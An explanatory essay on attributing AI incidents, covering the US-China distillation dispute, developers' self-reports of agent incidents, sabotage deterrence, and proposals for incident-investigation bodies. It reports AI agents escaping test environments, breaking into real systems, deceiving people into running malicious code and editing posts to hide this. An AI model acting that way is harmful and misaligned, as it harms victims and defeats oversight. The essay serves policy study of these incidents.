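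People can evidently use a stated probability, but real accusations rarely include one, so readers have to rely on whether they trust the speaker. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* reports surveys in which Americans' views on these questions were politically polarised, particularly about the threat from Russia. An accused state can also respond by pointing to the accuser's own conduct, as China did in September 2026. In survey experiments, such replies have reduced Americans' approval of their government's position and their support for punishing the other country, most of all when the misdeeds were similar and recent.

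### The distillation advisory

The NSA, FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published their advisory on distillation on Tuesday 8 September, a few weeks before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but accused Chinese firms of using it to extract restricted capabilities, routing requests through several channels to get access they were not entitled to. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), they also accused the firms of saving money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The agencies presented the firms' use of distillation as a security threat because better models could strengthen China's military and its hackers.

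China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere, including American companies, use to learn from one another's models. It said that calling the practice an attack showed American anxiety and a double standard, and that the advisory was meant to suppress competition. The ministry had said in July that many American firms distilled Chinese models. It now promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance, called on Washington to stop its "smears", and said the two countries should cooperate more.

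Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the Foreign Ministry did not address any of the claims about particular companies, the routing of requests or the shared subscriptions. The Commerce Ministry's defence doesn't address them either. Even if every lab distils, that doesn't excuse opening thousands of accounts under false identities. But the Chinese complaint that the agencies published no evidence is fair, even though Stan calls the advisory unusually specific. The ministry's July claim about American firms also came without published evidence.

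The companies' silence on the details is weak evidence either way. A guilty firm would probably say nothing, and an innocent one might also prefer to leave the matter to its government, especially since it would struggle to prove that it had not trained on something.

The date may have been deliberate, like that of the 2014 indictment, or the agencies might simply have finished their work that week. The public evidence doesn't settle which. The accusation did not stop the talks, after which Washington announced a channel with Beijing for AI incidents. But Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), in a joint study by American and Chinese institutions, warned that the two countries' different understandings of public attribution were increasingly damaging their relations.

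### China's accusations against American agencies

In September 2022, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security firm Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. They offered more evidence than governments usually do. Most of the tools they found matched or closely resembled NSA tools that an anonymous group had leaked several years earlier. Almost all the activity fell within American office hours, with none at weekends or on Memorial Day.

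The NSA is a plausible suspect, since spying on foreign military research is part of its job. But anyone could have used the leaked tools or worked American office hours. An American reader who dismisses China's case for that reason should apply the same standard to Western reports that rely on office hours and Chinese holidays.

In April 2025, police in Harbin offered rewards for three people they described as NSA agents and accused of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. China was now responding to American indictments by publicly naming alleged American hackers, as critics of Intrusion Truth had feared.

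### Accusers with something to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the Chinese firms they accuse, and Anthropic has also campaigned for tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China. Security firms sell protection against the groups they write about. Egloff and Smeets cite research showing that these firms under-report attacks on civil society groups, which are rarely good customers. A government may want public support for sanctions. On the day of the advisory, according to ABC News, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Egloff and Smeets' framework doesn't guard against accusations shaped by such interests, since they explicitly assume that governments don't knowingly accuse the wrong party.

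An accusation may be true even if the accuser stands to gain from it, but the bare statement is weaker evidence. If a company would accuse a rival almost as readily on weak evidence as on strong, its accusation has a likelihood ratio not far above 1, and readers should put nearly all the weight on whatever records come with it. An accuser's interests also affect which cases people hear about. An American lab that caught another American lab distilling its models might settle the matter privately, and readers would then think that only Chinese firms do it.

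Agreement between accusers helps if they have different interests or different evidence. When Anthropic, OpenAI and the American agencies all accuse Moonshot, their interests are largely the same, and the agencies may have relied on the companies' logs. Confirmation from a reseller or a former Moonshot employee would add more than a statement from another American company or agency.

### Developers that report on themselves

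A company that admits to causing an incident is usually more believable than one that accuses a rival, because the admission harms its own interests. Three organisations made such admissions within two weeks in the summer of 2026, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared the three accounts using information public by 5 August.

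| | OpenAI, 21 July | Anthropic, 30 July | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Agents got out of an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face | Models reached the real systems of three organisations from a test environment left online by mistake | An agent with deliberate internet access invented accounts and messaged real people to get them to run malicious code |
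| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, by reviewing 141,006 old test runs | The institute's security monitoring |
| Time before anyone noticed | Days | Months; the earliest incident was in April | Less than four days |
| Outside review | METR and Redwood Research | METR | METR, with the scope still under discussion |

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. As a result, three organisations learned of intrusions they had not noticed and would probably never have discovered otherwise. Egloff and Smeets' list of aims doesn't quite capture this benefit of publication.

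An operator's own report can matter even when the agent acts in public, as in the British case. The agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, and it considered adopting a new identity after a human reviewer challenged it. Anyone who later read only the public pages would have seen the edited posts. Several of the institute's agents also reused credentials that earlier ones had left behind, so activity from one account could have come from several agents. The institute told GitHub before publishing its report, and GitHub suspended the account and helped notify the people affected.

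These reports are more trustworthy about who was responsible than about why the incidents happened. Anthropic describes its incidents as a failure of the test environment, not an escape by the model, which may well be accurate but is also the more favourable description. Anthropic has its models' full reasoning, while the institute had only summaries from the models' providers, which it warns may be less faithful. The institute could not say when, or whether, the agent realised it was dealing with real people.

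Self-reports also leave out whatever the developer failed to find or preferred not to mention. OpenAI's account of its agents' activity on Hugging Face in May left out much of what an outside researcher later found. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

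He had reason to be angry even if little harm was done. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies ask which records of an agent's work would still exist 90 days later, and the Australian government faced roughly that question. If the portal kept its logs for a month or two, officials would have had to rely largely on OpenAI's word about what the agent took. How much to blame OpenAI for the delay depends on when it found out. If it discovered the breach in September, it needs better monitoring, but if it knew in June and waited, it deprived the victim of the chance to investigate, which is worse, and gave people reason to doubt its other reports.

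Companies have an incentive to disclose less in future. Other labs' lawyers will have noticed that California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on OpenAI's own published account. If candid reports lead to lawsuits and unreported incidents usually go undiscovered, fewer companies will search their old test runs as Anthropic did.

### Attribution and the threat of sabotage

The idea that states could deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects depends on attribution. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state seeking dominance through AI threatens its rivals because it could either succeed and dominate them or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project,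 and they have the means, from covertly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that AI superpowers already face this threat, and that it should discourage any of them from making such a bid.

Peter Wildeford's doubts about attribution apply here. A nuclear missile has a visible launch site, but a government may blame its own hardware when a rival degrades its training run. It will then repair the machines and continue training, without learning that the rival has set a limit on what it will tolerate.

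It could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a large training project has a 20% chance of a serious unexplained setback in any month without sabotage, and that sabotage would cause one 90% of the time. If the government thinks there is a 2% chance that a rival attacked this month, a setback raises that to about 8%:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.2} \approx 8\%$$

In a crisis, when the government thinks there is a 20% chance of an attack, the same setback raises that estimate to 53%. So governments are most likely to mistake a faulty chip for sabotage when they are most likely to retaliate. Anger makes this worse, since victims of an unclaimed attack tend to be more certain of the culprit than bystanders with the same evidence.

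A defender of MAIM could answer that deterrence doesn't require attribution, because a state that expects its project to be wrecked gains nothing by starting it, whoever the saboteur is. This works if sabotage reliably stops projects. Sabotage subtle enough to pass for bad luck will more often just delay them, and a state might accept that. Bombing a data centre would do more damage, but the victim could probably work out who did it and strike back, which makes the threat riskier to carry out.

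Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to keep the arrangement stable, which partly answer the objection. States would announce in advance how they would escalate, so a victim could compare a suspicious failure with its rivals' threats. Greater transparency about data centres would let rivals see what a project is doing before they decide whether to attack it. If states also shared failure records, outside experts might be able to tell a fault from an attack, although few governments would want to show a rival exactly how their systems break. Building data centres far from cities would limit the deaths if someone attacked the wrong one. A third country could still stage an attack in the style that a rival had announced.

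A saboteur could also use the private channel that Egloff and Smeets describe to tell only the victim what it had done. The victim would get the warning and face less public pressure to retaliate. But it would have to decide whether to believe the message, because a state that had done nothing could claim credit for a broken training run just as easily as Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed an attack on a data centre in Bahrain.

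## Proposals for standing attribution capacity

A government that received such a message would want someone it trusted to check the claim, but no organisation has that job. In 2026 the investigators were mostly the companies involved, outsiders they had invited, and volunteers reading public records. Researchers and officials have proposed several permanent arrangements, and some laws and agreements already cover parts of the work.

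### What a capable body would need

An investigator needs the records from both sides of an incident. Hugging Face had the attack log and OpenAI had the transcripts, but the two companies didn't connect them until eleven days after the first recorded action. The investigator also needs to run the model, because a transcript shows only what an agent did on one occasion, and repeated runs can show how often it behaves that way and what triggers the behavior.

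The staff need to understand both malware and language models, which are usually separate fields. Analysts had to know how Microsoft's tools label a program to expose the forged header in Olympic Destroyer, while finding the false outputs in OpenAI's transcripts required experience reading an agent's reasoning.

The body should also have its own computing power. METR and Redwood Research relied on OpenAI's models to analyse OpenAI's agents. A standing body could instead run an open-weight model on its own chips, much as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses its own laboratory to read flight recorders from the accidents it investigates.

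The last two requirements, legal powers and independence, conflict. OpenAI set the scope of the METR inquiry, and a body with subpoena power could have asked about the events OpenAI excluded. But only a state can grant that power, and a body that depends on a state for it would find it hard to accuse that state or its allies.

### An agency that can demand answers

Of these proposals, *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, would give government the strongest powers. Before releasing a frontier model, developers would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat, with test results to support each claim. Any event that weakens one of the claims would count as an incident. For example, if a developer had claimed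 that its model can't help a novice attack a power grid, and discovered a user getting that help, it would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, demand documents and access to the model, and order developers to change their safeguards.

Each part has a precedent. American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on how serious it is, and airlines must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. Ortega mentions the inspectors only as an example of a regulator changing its rules, but the same arrangement would suit AI developers well. A resident inspector could have asked why OpenAI resumed its tests so soon after the early warnings.

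Ortega's regime would probably not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because it applies to models that a developer has released to the public, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model in an internal test. Ortega says developers could in principle write cases for internal use as well. The proposal also doesn't specify how hard developers must look for incidents. Since the 24 hours start at discovery, a company with poor monitoring could comply and still report an incident weeks after it happened.

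The regime rewards developers for claiming as little as possible, because fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

The larger problem for attribution is the purpose of the investigation. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) gives the example of someone who uses a model to help make a bioweapon. The agency would find out how the user got past the safeguards and could then make developers improve them, but others would be responsible for identifying the user.

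### An accident investigator for AI

The NTSB's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* describes the board as an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. The board can subpoena records, and it lets airlines and manufacturers contribute experts because they know the equipment best. It looks for causes without assigning legal blame, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of damages suits. Companies can therefore be somewhat franker with it than with a court.

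People have proposed the same for AI. According to StateScoop, one guide calls incident investigation the next phase of AI governance and proposes that American states take it on, with public reports like the NTSB's. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the METR and Redwood report, praised the researchers but criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a law forcing companies to accept outside investigators after incidents above a set severity.

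The United States has tried a weaker version for ordinary hacking. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, brought together officials and company experts to study major intrusions, but it had no subpoena power. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were examining a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, November 2026) reports a proposal for a successor that would also cover AI.

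The NTSB's record shows some limits of the model. The board can recommend changes but not order them. In February 2026 it complained that a House bill would leave out many of the recommendations it made after a deadly midair collision near Washington, including one on collision-warning technology (NTSB, 2026). Its independence also depends on the president, who appoints its members. Local 10's *Trump administration abruptly removes the vice chair* (2025) reported one removal, and in August 2026 Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, warned that the five-member board could soon have only three members. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports that national agencies around the world publish too few of their accident reports.

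The model is also designed for accidents. When a crash looks like a deliberate crime, the FBI takes over and the NTSB assists. That division suits aviation, where investigators can often tell early on whether a crash was deliberate. After an AI incident, investigators may not know for weeks whether an agent acted alone, a person directed it or an outsider hijacked it, so an AI board would need to work with the police from the first day.

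### Government guidance and coordination

The US government has so far concentrated on telling companies how to prepare for AI incidents. At NIST's May 2026 workshop, staff from the agency and its AI testing centre, CAISI, proposed two categories of incident in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026): attacks on AI systems, and harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. They planned separate guidance for each. Model theft falls in the first category and distillation to produce an uncensored model falls in the second, although investigators would want many of the same account records for both.

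Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a presentation at the same workshop, warned that it is hard to work out causes from an AI system's observable behaviour. This became a practical problem in October, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) explains that these practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An event doesn't qualify if the primary cause was an adversary, for example someone who planted instructions for the agent to read. A company therefore has to know whether an adversary was the primary cause before it can classify the event. It would be better for companies to report events before classifying them.

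Otherwise, the practices are what an investigator would want. They include preserving evidence, keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agents did and looking for root causes before restarting a system. They also cover near misses. But they are voluntary, and the company investigates itself.

The White House has been more demanding. In October its new AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. This followed Anthropic's admission that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load.

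The think tank CNAS proposed a wider plan in November 2025. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, funding it adequately, and protecting whistleblowers. Officials would also draw up a plan for compulsory information sharing in case voluntary sharing failed. Government, companies and nonprofits would rehearse incidents together, and a new mechanism would review real ones afterwards. The plan would help responders find the right person to call, which took far too long in July 2026. Nobody would gain the power to open a company's logs unless the government adopted compulsory sharing.

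### Inquiries by invitation

METR published a framework for outside inquiries on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the framework. Investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the cause of the behaviour, such as training that had rewarded something similar.

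METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough inquiries would also retrain models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, much longer than the six-day inquiry at OpenAI.

The framework assumes the company knows the agents were its own. It would help investigators decide whether anybody ordered the harm and why the agents caused it, but it would not help them find an unknown operator.

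These inquiries also depend on the company's consent. Anthropic agreed to a METR review of its three test incidents, as Lowenstein Sandler's comparison noted, but it could have refused. METR's main leverage is that a refusal looks bad. METR says it has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly for investigating incidents, so it doesn't need the companies' money. But it needs their cooperation on other projects, such as its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and a company angered by an inquiry could end those too.

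### A panel without governments

The proposal closest to a court of attribution predates these incidents. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study funded by Microsoft, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts from security firms, universities and research institutes. Governments could volunteer information but couldn't be members, because Davis and colleagues thought that governments rely on secret evidence, accuse others for political reasons and would steer the panel away from their own operations.

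Only victims could bring a case, and the panel would choose which to take. Davis and colleagues suggest letting a minority of members accept a case, as four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can. Members would analyse the evidence separately, partly to protect their companies' methods, and then seek a consensus. The panel would show its findings to the relevant parties before publication so that they had time to object. It would publish its evidence, its confidence level and any dissent, but leave punishment to others.

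Earlier proposals by Microsoft and the Atlantic Council had included governments. They were modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which draws its authority from agreements between states. Davis and colleagues saw little chance of a similar treaty, because states disagreed about its content and the United States opposed an arms control agreement for cyber weapons. The Internet Governance Project noted similar reasons for keeping governments out of running the internet.

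Nobody built the panel, probably for several reasons. Without a treaty, its authority would have depended on a reputation it could earn only by working, and no one had a duty to start or fund it. Governments had little wish for an outsider to assess their accusations. Eichensehr found that four Western governments resisted even a legal standard of evidence. The possible members also became harder to bring together. Davis and colleagues' examples of members included CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Huawei and Kaspersky, and the United States later restricted trade with Huawei and banned sales of Kaspersky's software.

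AI agents pose a further problem for the design. Davis and colleagues expected that much of the evidence would be on the victim's network and that the victim would hand it over willingly. But when an agent uses a hosted model, the record that identifies the account is held by the model provider, which has no obligation to share it with the panel.

| Design | Access to logs and models | Staff and computing | Legal powers | Independence |
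|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega's agency | Can demand documents and model access | Not specified | Can also order fixes | Independent of companies, not of its government |
| An AI version of the NTSB | Can subpoena records | Own investigators and laboratory, with company experts | Can't order fixes | Protected by law, but the president appoints members |
| Egan and colleagues' plan | Voluntary at first | CAISI, with more money | None at first | Part of the government |
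| METR's framework | Whatever the company allows | Strong on model behaviour; partly uses the company's computing | None | Depends on companies for access |
| Davis and colleagues' panel | The victim's records, plus whatever others volunteer | Strong on malware; members use their own tools | None | Excludes governments, but members may compete with one another |

### What the law already requires

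California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which borrows heavily from SB 53, sets a 72-hour deadline starting 1 January 2027.

The California definition is narrow. It includes stolen weights or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, so a rival state could copy an American company's best model without triggering a report. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold.

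The contents of the reports wouldn't help much either. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't ask for addresses, account details or logs. The internal-use item is the most useful, since officials could learn from it that the developer was also the operator. But California exempts the reports from public records requests, so a victim abroad would probably never see one. Ezell and colleagues similarly criticize public incident databases for leaving out an agent's reasoning and browser history.

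OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation. GovAI recommends covering near misses and incidents during training and internal use, specifying the data that developers must keep, and requiring more reliable ways of linking agents to their operators. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases. These changes would do more for attribution than a shorter deadline.

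PYMNTS reports that a July 2026 congressional bill would require companies to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, and the department to tell Congress about the worst within 48 hours. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, which would add independent audits and an emergency authority. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes another bill, which would have NIST help counter distillation attacks.

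In the meantime, Congress relies on one-off inquiries. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the July attack, with answers due by 1 October. On 2 December, CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reported that House Democrats also planned to investigate AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. Such inquiries can embarrass a company into answering, but they are run with few technical staff and usually end when attention fades.

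### Channels between governments

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. A channel doesn't give either side evidence, but some messages sent through it would be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, a prompt admission that they had escaped from a test could stop Beijing from treating it as an American attack. The admission would be fairly believable because it would damage whoever made it. A denial would be much less useful, since a guilty government would send one too.

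The channel can only be as fast as the companies are at noticing incidents. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July, and Hoefer reports that the company noticed only in late September. Levite and colleagues also found that the two governments understand public attribution differently, so they would need to agree on whether a private message commits the sender to saying the same thing in public.

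Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert containing an agent's addresses or patterns of behaviour could help another company recognise the same agent, but the signatories have not yet said what an alert must contain.

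### One incident, two designs

Suppose an agent breaks into the billing system of a Dutch water company at midnight and, within three hours, copies customer records and deletes the backups. It uses a model hosted by an American developer, through the account of a reseller in a country that doesn't help American investigators. The attacker has told it to write its comments in Russian. Assume that Ortega's regime and the panel proposed by Davis and colleagues both exist.

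| Hours after the break-in | Ortega's regime | Davis and colleagues' panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | The developer's monitoring misses the agent, so the 24-hour deadline doesn't start | Nobody has asked for help |
| 8 | The water company finds the damage, but it has no duty to report and doesn't know which developer to call | The company submits its case and offers its logs |
| 24 | Nothing has happened | Members are deciding whether to take the case |
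| 72 | Dutch police send several developers some text that the agent had read. One finds it in a session, and its deadline starts | The panel accepts, and a small team signs confidentiality agreements |
| 96 | The developer reports the incident, and the agency asks for documents and access to the model | The team finds the Russian comments, gives them little weight and asks AI developers to search their logs. None has to agree |
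| 120 | The account leads to the reseller, which ignores the agency | The developers' lawyers are considering the request |
| 720 | The session survives because the developer saved it. The agency knows how the agent got past the safeguards but not who ran it | If no developer has saved the session, it may have expired. The panel can describe the attack but makes no judgement about who was behind it |

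Ortega's regime stalls first because nobody has told the developer about the attack, and again when the case crosses a national border. It gets as far as it does because of the police, who aren't part of its design. Ortega concedes that an effective regime may need a way for others besides developers to report incidents. The panel hears about the attack within hours but stalls when it needs the developer's records.

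A victim could ask an authority to make every participating provider save the sessions that were active during the attack, before anyone knew which provider's records were relevant. The providers would keep the copies for perhaps 90 days, and nobody could search them without legal approval. This wouldn't help if a customer's contract required the provider to store nothing, and it wouldn't make a reseller cooperate.

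### Objections and replies

Companies object that investigators would learn their secrets, and that plaintiffs would use candid reports against them, as California has done with OpenAI's reports. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early. The protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes, so that California could still sue OpenAI but would have to prove its case from other evidence. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law* that the existing liability shield for companies that share data on hacking threats lasts only until 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

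An investigative body may also come to serve the companies and governments it investigates. Industry supplies most of the experts, and governments can dismiss officials whose findings they dislike. Funding the body through a levy on all large developers would weaken any one company's influence, and fixed terms would make dismissals harder. Publishing dissents, as Davis and colleagues propose, would make pressure easier to see. Having two bodies with different sponsors would probably also help, because a company or government would then have to influence both.

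Cost is the weakest objection to standing attribution capacity, and finding enough qualified people would be harder than finding the money. METR documented 44 incidents at the major AI companies in a May 2026 report. If three people spent two months on each, the work would take 22 person-years and cost about $9 million at $400,000 per person a year. OpenAI's models were provided free for the Hugging Face inquiry, a use worth about $400,000, and the same for all 44 incidents would add nearly $18 million. The total of about $27 million is well under half of what METR raised in six months, and many of the incidents wouldn't need a full inquiry.

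The privacy objection is more serious. A body that can search AI companies' logs for an attacker's text can also search them for a journalist's sources or a dissident's plans. The canary protocol reduces this risk by keeping the search inside the provider, which returns only the matches. A court could approve each search, and the provider could later publish how many it had run. These safeguards don't protect users whose government controls the courts, so providers would have to refuse some authorities' requests. Incidents in a developer's own tests usually pose much less of a privacy problem because the records contain few if any customer conversations, so a new body could sensibly start with those incidents.

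Finally, some states won't cooperate with investigations. In response, Davis and colleagues cite two investigations into physical attacks, the sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan in 2010 and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. North Korea and Russia denied responsibility, but the international teams published enough technical evidence to persuade most outsiders. The research group Bellingcat independently strengthened the Flight 17 findings using public sources. AI incidents leave less for outsiders to examine. Anyone could photograph the aircraft's wreckage, but a reseller's customer list may exist only on a server in the country that refuses to help.
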